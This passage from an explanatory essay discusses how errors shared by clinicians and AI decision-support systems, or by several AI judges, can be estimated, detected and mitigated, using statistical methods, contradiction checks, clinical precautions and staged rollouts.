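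Applied to the Seoul cancers, it treats the radiologists as the first catch and the AI as the second. Both found 205 cancers, only the AI found 66, and only the radiologists found 38. If their errors were independent, the number that both missed would be about:

66 × 38 / 205 ≈ 12

The true number was 145, about 12 times the estimate. The method fails because it assumes that the AI is as good at finding the cancers radiologists miss as the ones they find. The AI found 84% of the cancers the radiologists found, but only 31% of those they missed.

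Even 145 may be too low, because it counts only cancers that doctors eventually found in some other way.

Shared mistakes can also mislead more elaborate methods. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method works with several raters and no answer key. It starts from something like a majority vote, estimates how reliable each rater is, gives reliable raters more weight, and repeats until the results settle. If two raters make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look reliable and makes an independent rater who corrects them look unreliable.

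Kohli tried this and another standard method on panels of nine AI judges. On the main set of questions, the panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Across all the tests, the methods closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two tests, but they must be given to two groups of patients. In a single group, two yes-or-no tests give three independent figures, too few to work out five unknowns: how often each test detects the disease, how often each clears a healthy person, and how common the disease is. A second group with a different rate of disease adds three figures but only one unknown, which is that rate. With six figures and six unknowns, the equations usually have a solution.

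This relies on the tests being equally accurate in both groups and making independent errors. Both conditions are doubtful in practice. If a hospital compared screening patients with patients who already had symptoms, the second group would probably have larger, more visible tumours.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that such assumptions are unavoidable. If two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, they may both be right or both be wrong, and their answers are the same either way.

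Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that two models share, even to someone who doesn't know the right answers. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and both also accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they share an error, because the two statements can't both be true. Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. On three sets of questions, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that pairs of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check is weakest for models that have learned to be consistent, because when they accept a false statement they also reject its true opposite, which leaves no contradiction to count.

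Knowing how strongly each pair of models' errors correlate is also not enough to predict how often all the models will be wrong together. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%.

These estimates can still serve as a lower limit. When errors are positively correlated, capture-recapture underestimates the number missed, so the Seoul hospital could have inferred that at least about 12 cancers were missed, but not that 12 was the likely total. A small audit could show by what factor the estimate falls short, and the hospital could then adjust later estimates by that factor.

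### Learning where both fail

Chan and colleagues suggest that a system could use the cases where neither party knows the answer "for semi-supervision or for improved representation learning". Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few cases with known answers and many without them. Audits and outcomes could supply the known answers. The model could then learn what the errors shared by the person and the system have in common, and send similar new cases for outside review.

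Chan and colleagues did not build this, and it seems nobody has yet built it for a person and a decision support system. One obstacle is that examples are scarce. If 1% of cases are joint errors, a hospital needs about 10,000 cases with known answers to collect 100 joint errors. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes a similar difficulty with learning to defer, which requires both the person's answer and the correct answer for each training case.

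Semi-supervised learning could make matters worse. In one common technique, the model labels the unknown cases itself whenever it is confident. If a hospital did this, or treated agreement between the doctor and the system as the correct answer, it would train the model on the errors it shares with the doctor as if they were correct.

In the closest working example, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal signals of two language models to find false claims that both models accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the tenth of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. On kinds of questions absent from its training data, its ranking was right only 64% to 66% of the time.

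The detector did not seem to find anything distinctive about shared errors, since it worked just as well with one model's signals as with both models'. A simpler tool, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better, at 90%. So the best way to find joint errors may just be a more accurate judge, which the hospital lacked. People have no internal signals for software to read, so a version for doctors would have to work from the case and the doctors' answers.

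### Acting when both might be wrong

A doctor usually has to act before any audit or follow-up can help. She can take an extra precaution when the chance that she and the system are both wrong is high enough to justify it, but she can't treat every decision they agree on as doubtful.

Suppose a further test costs 1 unit, catches half of all wrong decisions, and saves 100 units for each one it catches. It is worth doing if more than 2% of agreed decisions are wrong. In the earlier example, 1.2% of agreed decisions were wrong when errors were independent, and 6% were wrong when errors had a correlation of 0.5. The test is therefore worthwhile only when the errors are correlated, and a hospital that wrongly assumed independence would skip it.

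Imagine that Parker and the system had both favoured full-dose blood thinners for her patient with the small lung clot. She has several ways to limit the damage if they are wrong:

- She could start with a short-acting drug, which she can stop within hours if bleeding begins.
- She could look for clots in the legs with ultrasound, since finding one would strengthen the case for treatment.
- If the patient is stable, she could wait for a specialist to look at the scan.
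- She could tell the patient which symptoms mean coming straight back.

The last step takes almost no effort, and it works even when nobody knows what the mistake might be. If the yellow box had not appeared, the main remaining protection for the boy in Nairobi would have been clear instructions to his parents about when to bring him back.

The best extra test is one that would give a different result if the shared assumption were false. Suppose the doctor and the system both blame a patient's shortness of breath on a clot in the lung, but the cause is heart failure. Repeating the lung scan would only confirm the clot, while an ultrasound of the heart could reveal the heart failure.

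Delaying a decision or referring the case also has risks. A dangerous clot needs prompt treatment, and a specialist who sees that a doctor and an AI already agree may simply go along with them. Parker could reduce the second risk by sending the specialist the scan and the history without either opinion.

### When no checker is as good as the system

All of these precautions are harder to apply when the system is more accurate than anyone available to check it. A weaker checker can still be useful if it gets different cases wrong. The trivia teams were right less often than their AI teammates, but together they did much better than either did alone. However, the organisers had asked for questions on which each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, and this may not happen in real work. In a less encouraging example, the experts scored 34.2% on the contract questions that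 the AI got wrong.

Statistical corrections can't fully replace a better judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of verified cases needed by more than half. An audit that required 1,500 verified cases would still need at least about 750.

Those true answers must come from a source other than the checker's opinion. In medicine, they can come from biopsies, later scans and what happens to the patient. In some other tasks, answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a colleague can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A person can also spot a contradiction between two of the system's answers without being able to answer either question. But as systems become more accurate and consistent, their remaining errors are rarer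 and produce fewer contradictions, so people have to check more cases to find them.

When nobody can verify an answer in time, a clinic chain can still limit how many patients are affected by a mistake that the software and the clinician both make. If the chain installs new software everywhere at once, it may repeat the same mistake at every site before the first bad outcome appears. If it sees 10,000 patients a month and the software introduces such a mistake for 1% of them, 100 patients a month are affected. Starting with a tenth of the clinics would reduce that to about 10, and comparing them with the other clinics might reveal the problem.
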